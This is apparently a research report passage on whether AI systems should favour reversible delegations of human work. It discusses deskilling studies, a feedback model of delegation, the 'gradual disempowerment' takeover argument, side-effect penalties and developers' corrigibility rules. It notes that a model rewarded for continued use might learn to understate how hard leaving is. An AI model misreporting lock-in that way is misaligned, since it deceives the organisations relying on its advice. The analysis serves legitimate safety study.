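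One objection to the standard is that it doesn't define "unacceptably high" costs. An official who would spend $5 million to save an obscure beetle but not $5 billion has made some judgement about what the beetle might be worth, even if she never writes it down. The standard can also become expensive if officials apply it to each species separately, because costs that are acceptable for each species may be unacceptable in total.

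People sometimes defend the standard as protection against the worst outcome, a defense that works only if they count a missed discovery as a loss. In the land example, developing now guarantees the planner 60 plus whatever it earns today, while waiting guarantees only 60. If she cares only about her lowest possible payoff, she will develop for any gain today, however small, but if she cares about her largest regret, she will develop only if doing so earns at least 20 today.

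### Preparing for surprises

A planner may know from experience that her list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, ask what she should do. She cannot say which hazards she has missed, but if earlier projects of the same kind brought hazards that nobody had considered, she can reasonably infer that hers may too.

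In the model, a decision-maker can approve or reject a project, and she can first pay for a study that would reveal any hazard she has overlooked. Suppose, using invented figures, that the project brings a benefit of 10, the hazard she knows about will cost 2 on average, and a study costs 1. There is also a 40 percent chance, unknown to her, that the project involves another hazard with an average cost of 25.

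| Choice | Expected result on her own model | Expected result for someone who knows every hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −1.2 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless a new hazard appears | 7 | 3.8 |

The chooser can see only the middle column, where the study is a waste of money. Grant and Quiggin point out that a precaution can never do better than maximising expected utility when judged by the chooser's own model, and will usually do worse. She therefore has to justify a precaution by her record of past surprises, or accept it as advice a better-informed outsider might give.

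Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, she must "exclude any strategy that is subject to unfavorable surprises" if she has a secure option with no such surprises. In the example, this means rejecting the project without even studying it, because bad news from the study would leave her 1 worse off. Grant and Quiggin think this is excessive. Their modified form permits a risky strategy if it includes a fallback that limits the loss to a known amount, smaller than the expected gain if there is no surprise. Here she can pay for the study and reject the project if the study reveals a new hazard.

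They prove that the modified form does better than the strong one if the chance of a surprise is below 50 percent. In the example, the modified form is better unless that chance exceeds 87.5 percent. The planner still can't calculate her expected gain, because she can't infer the probability of the next surprise from past ones. In *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, Grant and Quiggin later provided axioms for this procedure, in which a person first rules out some options and then applies ordinary decision theory to the rest.

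Of these approaches, this is perhaps the closest to a direct argument for reversibility, since a fallback lets the planner back out with known consequences. But it helps only if she discovers the surprise before the damage is done. If she approves the project without a study, she discovers the hidden hazard only when the harm occurs, and by then her right to reject the project is useless.

Grant and Quiggin also answer Sunstein's complaint that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action. Their rules apply only if a secure option exists, so they never rule out every option. But it can be hard to know whether the status quo is secure. For the authority with the polluted lake, leaving things alone was the dangerous choice. The argument also depends on most surprises being unpleasant. That may be right for chemical plants, but a country that rejected every medicine with unknown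 effects would also lose the unexpected benefits.

The strongest practical argument for this approach is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer who expects a regulator to approve his project has no reason to pay for a study, because the results could only give her grounds to refuse. If she rejects projects that nobody has studied, he will pay for a study whenever he thinks the project is worth the expense. She then gets better information without having to estimate the chance of a surprise.

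### What a rule without a forecast can claim

These approaches can give very different answers in the same situation. In the table, developed land is worth 60, preserved land is worth either 0 or 100, and the planner will learn which if she waits.

| Rule | What she needs to know | What developing must earn extra today |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The payoffs and their probabilities, here even odds | More than 20 |
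| Worst case over a range of probabilities | The payoffs and the range, here 30 to 70 percent | More than 12 |
| Worst payoff | The payoffs | Anything above 0 |
| Minimax regret | The payoffs | More than 20 |
| Safe minimum standard | The point of no return and the cost of staying above it | Enough to make preserving unacceptably costly |
| Kreps's ranking of menus | That she can still develop later | No figure |

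If developing today earns nothing extra, none of these rules gives the planner a reason to do it now. If she waits, she can still develop next period and receive the same 60, so she is at least as well off in every possible future, and better off in any future where preserved land proves more valuable. She can reach this conclusion without probabilities or even a complete list of outcomes, as long as she is sure that she loses nothing by waiting, that she can still develop later on the same terms, and that waiting does not close off other options.

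This argument no longer decides the choice once developing earns anything extra, because in some futures she will wish she had taken the gain. She can still defend waiting if the gain is small. By the reasoning used for the lease sale, she should give up a gain of 1 if she thinks the chance that preserved land will be worth 100 is above 2.5 percent, but a gain of 10 only if she thinks that chance is above 25 percent. A general preference for reversible choices can therefore decide between options whose costs are equal or close, but it cannot determine how large a benefit would justify giving up reversibility.

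## How reversible it is to delegate work to AI

Preferring reversible choices helps only people who can tell which choices are reversible. People can easily misjudge this when they delegate work to AI, because the software is both the most visible part of the delegation and the easiest to undo.

Suppose an insurer has 200 claims assessors, each of whom settles 500 claims a year. It hands their work to an AI system and stops training new assessors. Five years later, when only 30 are left, the insurer discovers that the system has been underpaying people with back injuries. It can switch the system off in an afternoon, but the remaining assessors can settle only 15,000 of the 100,000 claims it receives a year. If training takes three years and each experienced assessor can train two people at a time, the insurer will have 90 assessors after three years and more than 200 only after six. Policyholders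 can't wait that long, so the insurer will probably leave the system running and try to repair it.

If the insurer had kept 67 assessors, it could have returned to full strength in three years. It would have had to pay the extra 37 to make that faster recovery possible, and their wages would have looked like waste in any year when the system worked well.

### What has to survive

To take work back from AI, an organisation needs access to its data and systems, people who can do the work, alternative suppliers or staff, the legal authority to make the change, and the will to make it.

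An organisation may have trouble using its data without its supplier, even if it owns the data. The insurer's files may be readable only with the supplier's software, and nobody may have recorded the reasons for past decisions. *Who Can Change Course?* lists what leaving a cloud provider can involve: rewriting applications for a different interface, moving large datasets, replacing the services that check identities and monitor the system, rebuilding customised models, and retraining staff. A state with full legal authority over a public service can still be unable to change the provider without disrupting the service.

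The insurer can partly make up for lost skill by hiring assessors from competitors, as long as competitors still have them. It could also buy a different AI system, which would free it from its current supplier, but the work would still be delegated.

The review illustrates the need for authority with two imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital cannot safely run the service without it. In the other, switching systems would be technically simple, but nobody has a duty to consider evidence that the current one is faulty. The second hospital lacks "authoritative corrigibility", the review's term for a working route by which a well-founded challenge reaches someone who can change the practice.

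The authority to take work back from an AI system only helps if people are willing to use it. The managers who bought the system may not want to admit that it was a mistake, and going back to human work usually means slower service and higher costs at first.

A contract clause that lets the insurer leave, or a list of alternative suppliers, is therefore weak evidence that it could take the work back. The review gives more weight to a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and experts who are still on the staff. The insurer could go further and have people settle a random 5 percent of claims without AI, which would take ten assessors at 500 claims each. This would show whether those assessors could still do the work, but not whether the insurer could find the other 190 it would need to settle every claim. Few institutions seem to publish evidence of this kind. The review compares the United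 States, China and France using published indicators, and finds that these largely don't measure whether exit is feasible.

### Evidence on lost skill

Researchers have studied skill more closely than the other conditions, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

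*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), with a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

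This could mean that doctors had begun to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, and the patients in the two periods differed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3 percent, also lower than before AI arrived. Either AI made up for only part of the doctors' lapse, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy stayed the same.

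To test what happens when doctors stop using AI, a Norwegian trial followed 13 of them through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their detection rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

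| Doctors | When they worked without AI again | Detection before AI | Detection without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | On some days, while using AI on others | 28.4 percent | 22.4 percent |
| 6 experienced, Norway | After AI was gone | 28.3 percent | 27.2 percent |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | After AI was gone | 31.9 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither Norwegian change is statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, so a moderate loss remains possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors had changed a habit rather than lost an ability, and the delegation was reversible in this respect.

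Other evidence is thin. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors. Those who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve without AI, while the others did not change significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating in a published reply to critics.

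One of the letters they were answering came from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025, under the same title as the study), who dispute that a fall in unaided performance is necessarily harmful. They argue that doctors with a reliable tool may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails, and they recommend regular practice with AI switched off.

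The colonoscopy studies probably understate how much skill people lose when they delegate a whole task to AI, because a doctor using AI still steers the camera and watches the screen. An assessor whose claims go to a machine no longer practises assessing them.

A newcomer may also never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) let school pupils practise mathematics with GPT-4, in an experiment described in Heydari's *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (2026). The pupils did better while they had it, but afterwards they did worse than pupils who had never used it. A tutoring version, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the rest. These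 experiments were short, but they matter for reversibility because a profession can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, if the newcomers who replace its members never learn it.

Heydari also describes how declining skill can make delegating work to AI look better. Suppose people working with AI score 90 and people working alone score 80. A few years later, the scores are 85 and 70. The apparent advantage of AI has risen from 10 points to 15, although the assisted work has become worse. A manager who looks only at the gap will conclude that the organisation should delegate more.

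### How early gains can become lasting losses

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), a mathematical model turns this into a feedback loop. A learner faces a stream of similar tasks. Her skill $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and she delegates a share $p$ of the tasks to an AI with skill $\theta_a$. The average error is $(1-\theta)^2$ on tasks she does herself and $(1-\theta_a)^2$ on tasks the AI does. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

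$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

In the first equation, she learns from the tasks she does and loses skill through those she delegates, where $\Delta$ is the strength of the decay. In the second, she delegates more when the AI's errors are smaller than hers and less when they are larger. The number $\kappa$ measures how quickly she adjusts.

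If she always delegated the same share, her skill would settle at

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

With $\Delta=2$ and 30 percent of tasks delegated, this is 0.54, whatever her initial skill. Her loss from delegating would be limited and predictable.

When she adjusts her delegation to results, there are two stable outcomes. Either she becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or she loses all her skill and delegates everything. A curve divides the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other, and it passes through the point

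$$\theta=\theta_a,\qquad p=\frac{1-\theta_a}{1-(1-\Delta)\theta_a}.$$

With $\Delta=2$ and an AI of skill 0.5, a learner who starts out exactly as good as the AI ends up skilled if she delegates less than a third of her tasks at first, and unskilled if she delegates more. Two such learners who start at 30 and 40 percent end up at opposite extremes. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a learner who matches it must start below 11 percent to end up skilled. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI always enlarges the set of starting points that lead to lost skill.

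Now suppose her skill is 0.4, the AI's is 0.5, and she delegates 30 percent of her tasks, with $\Delta=2$ and $\kappa=3$. Her average error at the start is 0.327, compared with 0.36 without the AI. Her own skill improves slightly at first. But the AI is still better, so she delegates more, practises less and starts to get worse. Eventually the AI does everything, with an error of 0.25. If she had worked without it, her skill would have passed the AI's fairly early and her error would have approached zero.

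The loss lasts because she keeps choosing to delegate. Without the AI, her skill would recover under the first equation, though more slowly the further it had fallen. In the model's units of time, getting back to a skill of 0.5 takes 0.7 from 0.4, 3.1 from 0.1 and 5.6 from 0.01. Like the copper producers who kept their mines open when prices were low, she is free to stop, but stopping always looks worse at the moment of choice, and she would lose more by stopping the longer she waits.

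Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and have not fitted it to data on real learners. They find the same two outcomes in several variants, including one in which a person also learns from studying the AI's work and keeps some skill even when she delegates everything. They assume that a person can eventually become perfect and the AI cannot. With an AI of skill 0.95, the permanent error is only 0.0025, so delegating everything barely lowers quality. Her skill still disappears, and she would notice only if she needed to work without the AI or to judge whether it was right.

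### When reversible steps add up

The learner makes all the decisions about her own work, but in an economy many people decide separately whether to delegate work to AI. Each person's ability to take the work back may depend on what the others have done.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future by delegating work to AI, even if no AI system seizes power. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and officials. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, organisations that replace people with AI will outcompete those that don't. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

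People ordinarily use one institution to correct another, for example by passing laws to protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this would become harder, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence law and public opinion. They conclude that people's loss of influence could become permanent and might end in human extinction. They also conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss.

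The argument rests on incentives, and nobody has measured how much of people's influence depends on their work. Pensioners keep their incomes and votes after they retire, but they live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their case does not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed. Another objection is that a group can lose relative power and still become better off, as many aristocrats did during industrialisation. That bears on whether the change would be bad, but it gives no reason to think people could reverse it.

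Handovers of work to AI that are each reversible can be irreversible together, because the costs of undoing them add up. An organisation could undo them all by working backwards only if it could afford every step. On the definition of flexibility that Graham-Tomasi took from Jones and Ostroy, reversibility depends on a budget. With a budget of 5, an organisation can undo any one of twenty handovers that cost 1 each to reverse, but not all twenty.

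Reversal can also fail because firms share the means of reversing. Suppose there are ten insurers, and one that wants to take its claims work back from AI has to recruit assessors from those still training them. This costs 10 million divided by the number of other insurers that still train assessors, and going back is worth 4 million if the AI turns out to be faulty.

| Insurers that have handed over | Insurers still training | Cost for one of them to go back | Worth going back? |
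|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | No |

Each of the first seven insurers could have checked whether its handover was reversible and correctly found that it was. The eighth handover makes all eight irreversible, although nothing has changed inside the other seven firms, so a check made at the start can go out of date. If all ten insurers hand over in the same year, each may expect to pay 1.1 to go back, but none of them will be able to return.

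Krutilla and Leopold described the same difficulty with separate decisions about wild places and vacant lots, but here the earlier choices change as well. An insurer has no commercial reason to count the 4 million option that its competitors lose. A regulator could count it, but she would have to track how many firms still train assessors and have some idea of how many are needed.

### Measures from machine learning

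Machine learning researchers have tried to quantify reversibility so that artificial agents can take it into account and avoid side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands on the shortest route to its goal. An early idea was to penalise the agent if it could no longer return to its starting state. But once the agent has broken one vase, breaking others doesn't increase the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead compare everything the agent can still reach with everything it could have reached otherwise. The penalty for being in state $s_t$ is

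$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\},$$

where $s'_t$ is the baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and $S$ is the set of all states. $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The agent subtracts a multiple of $d$ from the reward for its task. In a small grid world where a box blocks the way, a suitable penalty makes it take a longer route so as not to push the box into a corner, from which it could never retrieve it.

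An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline may interfere with changes it did not cause, such as a person eating his dinner. The stepwise baseline instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The agent has a list of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and its penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

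$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_{R_i}$ is how well it could go on to achieve goal $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it does not need. In grid worlds the method worked even when the auxiliary goals were random.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a larger set of environments with patterns that grow and move, and found that one random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects. Grinsztajn and colleagues (*There Is No Turning Back*, 2021) dropped the list of states and trained an agent to guess which of two observations came first. If the agent can reliably tell, the change between them is probably hard to reverse, as when a vase breaks. Nayebi (*Core Safety Values for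 Provably Corrigible Agents*, 2025) made a form of attainable utility preservation one of an agent's five objectives, ranked below deferring to people and keeping its off switch usable.

None of these results shows that an agent could measure whether a society can take back work it has delegated to AI. Suppose a designer describes the insurer only by whether its software is on or off. Each state can be reached from the other, so handing over the work has a relative-reachability penalty of 0. If the description also records whether the insurer has any assessors, there are four states. Once the assessors have left for good, only two of the four can be reached, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty reflects the loss only because the designer already knew that assessors mattered.

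The measure also counts every state equally. If the description of a state includes whether a certain coffee mug is intact, breaking the mug puts half the states out of reach, just as losing the assessors does. A designer can weight the states differently, but then she has to judge what society would want to recover.

The penalty also measures what the agent can reach, which may differ from what people can reach. A very capable AI might be able to train new assessors if told to, so by this measure nothing is lost. But the insurer's staff would have to find the fault and give the order, and they may be unable to do either. To know that assessors will leave after a handover, the agent also needs a model of how people and firms respond. A general preference for reversibility was supposed to make that forecast unnecessary.

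Even with a good model, penalizing each agent separately can miss a loss that many small steps cause together. Suppose the insurance industry can rebuild its workforce as long as at least three of the ten insurers still train assessors, and each insurer has its own AI agent with its own penalty. If the other nine insurers keep training, one handover leaves the workforce recoverable, so the agent's penalty is zero. If the other nine have all handed over, the workforce is already beyond recovery, so the penalty is again zero. An agent is penalized only if its handover reduces the number of insurers still training from three to two. If all ten hand over at once, none is penalized, because no single insurer could have kept the workforce recoverable by continuing to train. A penalty on their joint action would account for the loss, but somebody would need authority over all ten insurers to impose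 it.

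## Should AI systems favour reversible delegations without forecasting their effects?

Nobody has authority over the AI agents of all ten insurers. But if all ten use a model from the same developer, that developer already influences how each agent treats a handover. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow those documents.

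### What the companies ask of their models

According to *Claude's Constitution*, which covers Anthropic's general-access models, humanity can get some things wrong in the transition to powerful AI but has to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". Anthropic wants its model, Claude, never to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. In less clear cases, Claude should consider how reversible the harm from a concentration of power would be. Anthropic also thinks people should be extremely cautious about giving AI systems high-stakes power that could not be taken back, and it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

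OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new edition with the August one. OpenAI's models must now cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and no instruction in a conversation can override this. OpenAI also says that people should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. It objects to control of AI by a few in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026).

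A separate rule deals with side effects, such as an agent deleting files while it tidies a folder. A model needs explicit and specific permission before it burdens the user more than her request implies, or harms other people more than social norms allow. Until October no instruction could override this rule, but a user can now waive it by saying so clearly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) also reports this change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets it but mentions a view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition.

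These rules fit an agent about to wipe a database better than an insurer about to stop training assessors. OpenAI's idea of minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A shortage of assessors in fifteen years may not be foreseeable, and the model would only be helping the insurer cause it. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. A general preference for reversible delegations could guide that judgement, but it needs its own justification.

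### The argument in six premises

The case for such a preference can be set out as follows.

1. People will learn more about what delegating work to AI does.
2. An AI system can tell which delegations will be harder to undo.
3. A reversible delegation preserves people's ability to use what they learn.
4. People will notice harm in time and act on it.
5. The benefit of keeping a delegation reversible exceeds its cost.
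6. An AI system is a proper party to apply the preference.

### Will people learn more?

The Polish colonoscopy study supports the first premise. It appeared within four years of the centres introducing AI, and hospitals can use its results without anyone having needed to predict them.

AI may change faster than researchers can study it. By the time a hospital learns how a system from 2021 affects its doctors, it may have bought a different one. Learning can also become harder as adoption spreads. If every hospital adopts AI in the same year, researchers will have no hospitals without AI to compare them with. Doctors who trained with AI may also be worse at spotting its mistakes.

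Much of what researchers learn is about people, though, and will still apply to the next system. How quickly an unused skill fades, or whether firms keep training staff they don't currently need, depends only partly on the software a firm bought. The loss of comparisons is more serious. Researchers need some hospitals to delay adoption, and a preference for reversible handovers does not ensure that, because every hospital could adopt a reversible system at once.

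### Can an AI system tell what will be hard to undo?

An AI system can sometimes tell which of two plans is more flexible by comparing them, without forecasting anything about society. Suppose the insurer has two plans that both give all claims to AI, but the second also keeps 67 assessors and stores a copy of the files in a format that other suppliers can read. Anything the insurer could do after the first plan it could also do after the second, except spend the extra money that the second plan costs. The second plan is therefore more flexible by Graham-Tomasi's definition.

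Many choices are harder to rank. One plan may keep the assessors but lock the files into a supplier's software, while another keeps the files open but lets the assessors go. To rank these, the model would have to make forecasts about labour markets and suppliers. It would have to predict whether rehiring people or recovering data will be easier after bad news, when competitors may be trying to do the same.

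The model can still list what the insurer would give up under each plan and leave its managers to rank the plans. This ability is more modest than the one in the premise, but it may be enough for advice. The danger is that the insurer will be falsely reassured, because correct advice can become outdated when its competitors delegate too.

Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn more when customers delegate more. A model whose training rewards continued use might therefore learn to understate how hard it is to leave. Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. That instruction is welcome, but an insurer would have better evidence if someone who doesn't sell AI compared the model's advice about leaving with what happened to firms that tried to leave.

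### Does reversibility preserve the use of learning?

Someone who can take work back has every choice open to someone who can't, plus one more. This is why quasi-option value is never negative in the two-period model, and the third premise applies the same reasoning to delegation.

The option to revoke a delegation protects only against future harm, because revoking it does not undo what the AI has already done. *Metis AI* gives examples of digital acts with irreversible consequences, including a judge's sentence, a financial trade and the start of chemotherapy. A court might hand sentencing to an AI system under a contract that it can cancel at any time. If the system proves unjust, cancelling the contract would protect future defendants, but it would not give back the extra year a prisoner has already served.

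Another difficulty is that making a handover safer gives firms a reason to hand over more. In Gans's model, adopting AI can be worthwhile because the firm is able to withdraw it. An AI system that helps each firm prepare a way back may therefore persuade more firms to go ahead, and if the eighth insurer does so, none of the eight can go back.

A defender of the preference for reversible delegation can reply that it concerns only how to carry out a handover, and that the insurer has already decided to make one. In that case, the reversible version is at least as good, apart from its cost. This reply does not work for a firm that is still deciding whether to make one. Being able to reverse the handover may be a good reason for that firm to proceed, even though its decision makes the other firms' positions worse.

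### Will people notice harm and act on it?

The following illustration is this report's own, and its figures are invented. Keeping a delegation revocable costs $c$. The delegation turns out to be harmful with probability $p$. If it does, people notice in time with probability $q$, and those who notice withdraw the work with probability $r$. By withdrawing they avoid further harm of $h$ and lose further benefits of $b$. Revocability pays when

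$$c<pqr\,(h-b).$$

If $h$ is 60 and $b$ is 10, withdrawing a harmful delegation saves 50. With $p$ at 0.02, $q$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 0.8, the chance that people find a harm and stop it is 0.008, so revocability is worth up to $0.008\times50=0.4$. If people are much less likely to notice the harm, with $q$ at 0.05, revocability is worth up to 0.04. An organisation that must give up 0.1 to keep a delegation revocable should do so in the first case but not in the second.

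| Term | Is it a forecast? | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, the cost of staying able to withdraw | Partly, because wages and contract terms may change | The organisation and its suppliers |
| $p$, the chance of harm | Yes | Researchers or regulators with records of similar handovers |
| $q$, the chance of noticing in time | Yes | Auditors, who can plant errors and count how many the staff find |
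| $r$, the chance of acting | Yes | The organisation, from rehearsals and from how it treated earlier warnings |
| $h$, the harm still avoidable | Yes | The people affected, and economists who study them |
| $b$, the benefit lost by withdrawing | Yes | The organisation, from its results so far |

A model in a single conversation could estimate $c$, and perhaps $b$, from what the user tells it. It would need to get the other figures from outside the conversation.

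Records of past handovers provide only limited evidence of safety. An organisation would need to see about 150 handovers go well, and be sure that it had missed no harm, before it could rule out a 2 percent chance of harm with 95 percent confidence. If $q$, the chance of noticing a harm, is 0.05, its records will show harm in only one handover in a thousand when the true rate is one in fifty.

That low recorded rate gives the right value for revocability, since the formula depends only on the product $pq$. But it can mislead a manager about what to do next, because the rate is low both when harm is rare and when harm is common but goes unnoticed. She can stop worrying in the first case but should spend money on monitoring in the second. Raising $q$ from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the value of revocability from 0.04 to 0.4, so in this example better monitoring is worth 0.36 to an organisation that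 can already reverse the delegation, and close to nothing to one that can't.

Some harms will be hard to notice however carefully people look. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* makes this point about breaches of a developer's own rules, since a user may not realise that a model has manipulated them. Slow structural effects are also hard to notice, because they have no victim who could complain about a particular decision.

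Supporters of the preference could work backwards from the cost, as with the lease sale. If $c$ is 0.1 and withdrawal would save 50, revocability is worthwhile when the chance of finding and stopping a harm is above one in 500. Somebody still has to judge whether the chance is that high, but this is easier than estimating it exactly. Without any figures, a model can show only that the right-hand side is not negative when $h$ exceeds $b$, not how large it is.

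### If later decision-makers choose badly

The formula assumes that people withdraw a delegation only when it is harmful. They may also withdraw a harmless one, perhaps after an alarming news story or because a new manager dislikes AI. If the chance of this is $f$, and they again lose benefits of $b$, revocability is worth

$$pqr\,(h-b)-(1-p)\,f\,b.$$

In the first case above, the value falls to zero when the false-alarm rate $f$ is only about 4 percent, because harmless delegations outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

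This objection also applies to the original theory. Arrow and Fisher's planner makes both decisions herself and has the same aims each time. In the example where developed land is worth 60 and preserved land is worth 0 or 100, she expects 80 next period if she will choose correctly. A successor who always chose wrongly would preserve the land when it was worth 0 and develop it when it was worth 100, for an average of 30. The planner therefore gains from leaving the choice open only if her successor will choose correctly more than 60 percent of the time. Below that, she would do better to develop the land herself.

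A successor may also have different aims. If a government lets an impartial AI system award public contracts and keeps the right to end the arrangement, a corrupt successor could end it and give the contracts to friends. People who fear this may want to make a good arrangement permanent.

The people deciding now may be the ones with bad judgement, and they have seen less evidence than their successors will. A person who doubts everyone's judgement, including her own, therefore has little reason to favour a permanent delegation, which nobody could correct. But successors who have relied on AI for years may be worse at evaluating it, so more evidence won't necessarily lead them to better decisions.

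Organisations can reduce the problem by making withdrawal possible but not too easy. In the example, a 5 percent chance of a mistaken withdrawal makes revocability worth −0.09. If a second reviewer must agree to every withdrawal, and she approves 90 percent of the justified ones and 20 percent of the mistaken ones, the value of revocability rises to 0.36 − 0.10, or about 0.26.

### Who pays for reversibility

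The fifth premise can be true for society and false for the firm that has to pay. If the firm bears only half of the harm of 60, withdrawing saves it 30 − 10 = 20, and revocability is worth 0.16 to the firm but 0.4 to society. The firm will therefore not pay 0.3 for revocability, even though it is worth more than that to society. If the firm bears less than a sixth of the harm, it would not withdraw even if it could, so it has no reason to pay anything for revocability.

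Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips the safeguard can charge less. AI developers face similar pressure, since a model that keeps suggesting more expensive arrangements may lose customers to one that just does the work. Anthropic describes its commercial success as central to its mission and says that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe.

Customers could less easily avoid the preference if all the main developers trained it into their models. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?*, a checklist for deciding which behaviours developers should specify in public, lists whether a published rule would help society converge on a desirable standard as one consideration. But a developer could still drop a published rule that lost it business. A regulator could do more by requiring insurers themselves to keep their delegations reversible. Every insurer would then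 bear the cost, whichever AI system it used, and the models would not have to persuade anyone.

### Does expected-value optimisation undervalue options?

If *Metis AI* is right that expected-value optimisation undervalues keeping options open, that is a reason to give the AI system itself a preference for reversible choices. The paper argues that an optimising system will commit "too early, too aggressively". It cites Dixit and Pindyck for the claim that a rational threshold for irreversible action reflects what the decision-maker gives up rather than the expected outcome. It concludes that optimisation suits reversible tasks but is the wrong approach to irreversible ones.

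The theory does not support this contrast. The value a company gives up by investing is itself an expected value, because it depends on what the company would probably do later.

An AI system might have to choose between a permanent handover and a revocable one that is worth 0.1 less before counting the later decision about whether to revoke it. If the system ignores that decision, it will choose the permanent handover. If it includes the decision, it adds 0.4 to the value of the revocable handover and chooses that instead. It maximises expected value in both calculations, but the first is mistaken because it leaves out the later decision.

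Real AI systems may well stop looking ahead too early, so part of the claim is right. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system earns rewards for what happens within a training episode. If an insurer decides to take back its claims handling after five years, that decision is made by people and falls far outside any such episode, so the system may never learn to account for it. The problem then lies in how long a period the rewards cover and whose choices they include.

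A developer could use the dam from the first example to test whether a system includes the value of learning. The planner should wait if a survey is coming and build if none is. A system that ignores later decisions will build in both cases, while one that has only learned to avoid irreversible acts will wait in both. Only the system that always builds would benefit from an extra preference for reversibility. A system that gets both cases right already includes the value of learning, so the extra preference would count it twice.

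### One policy across millions of conversations

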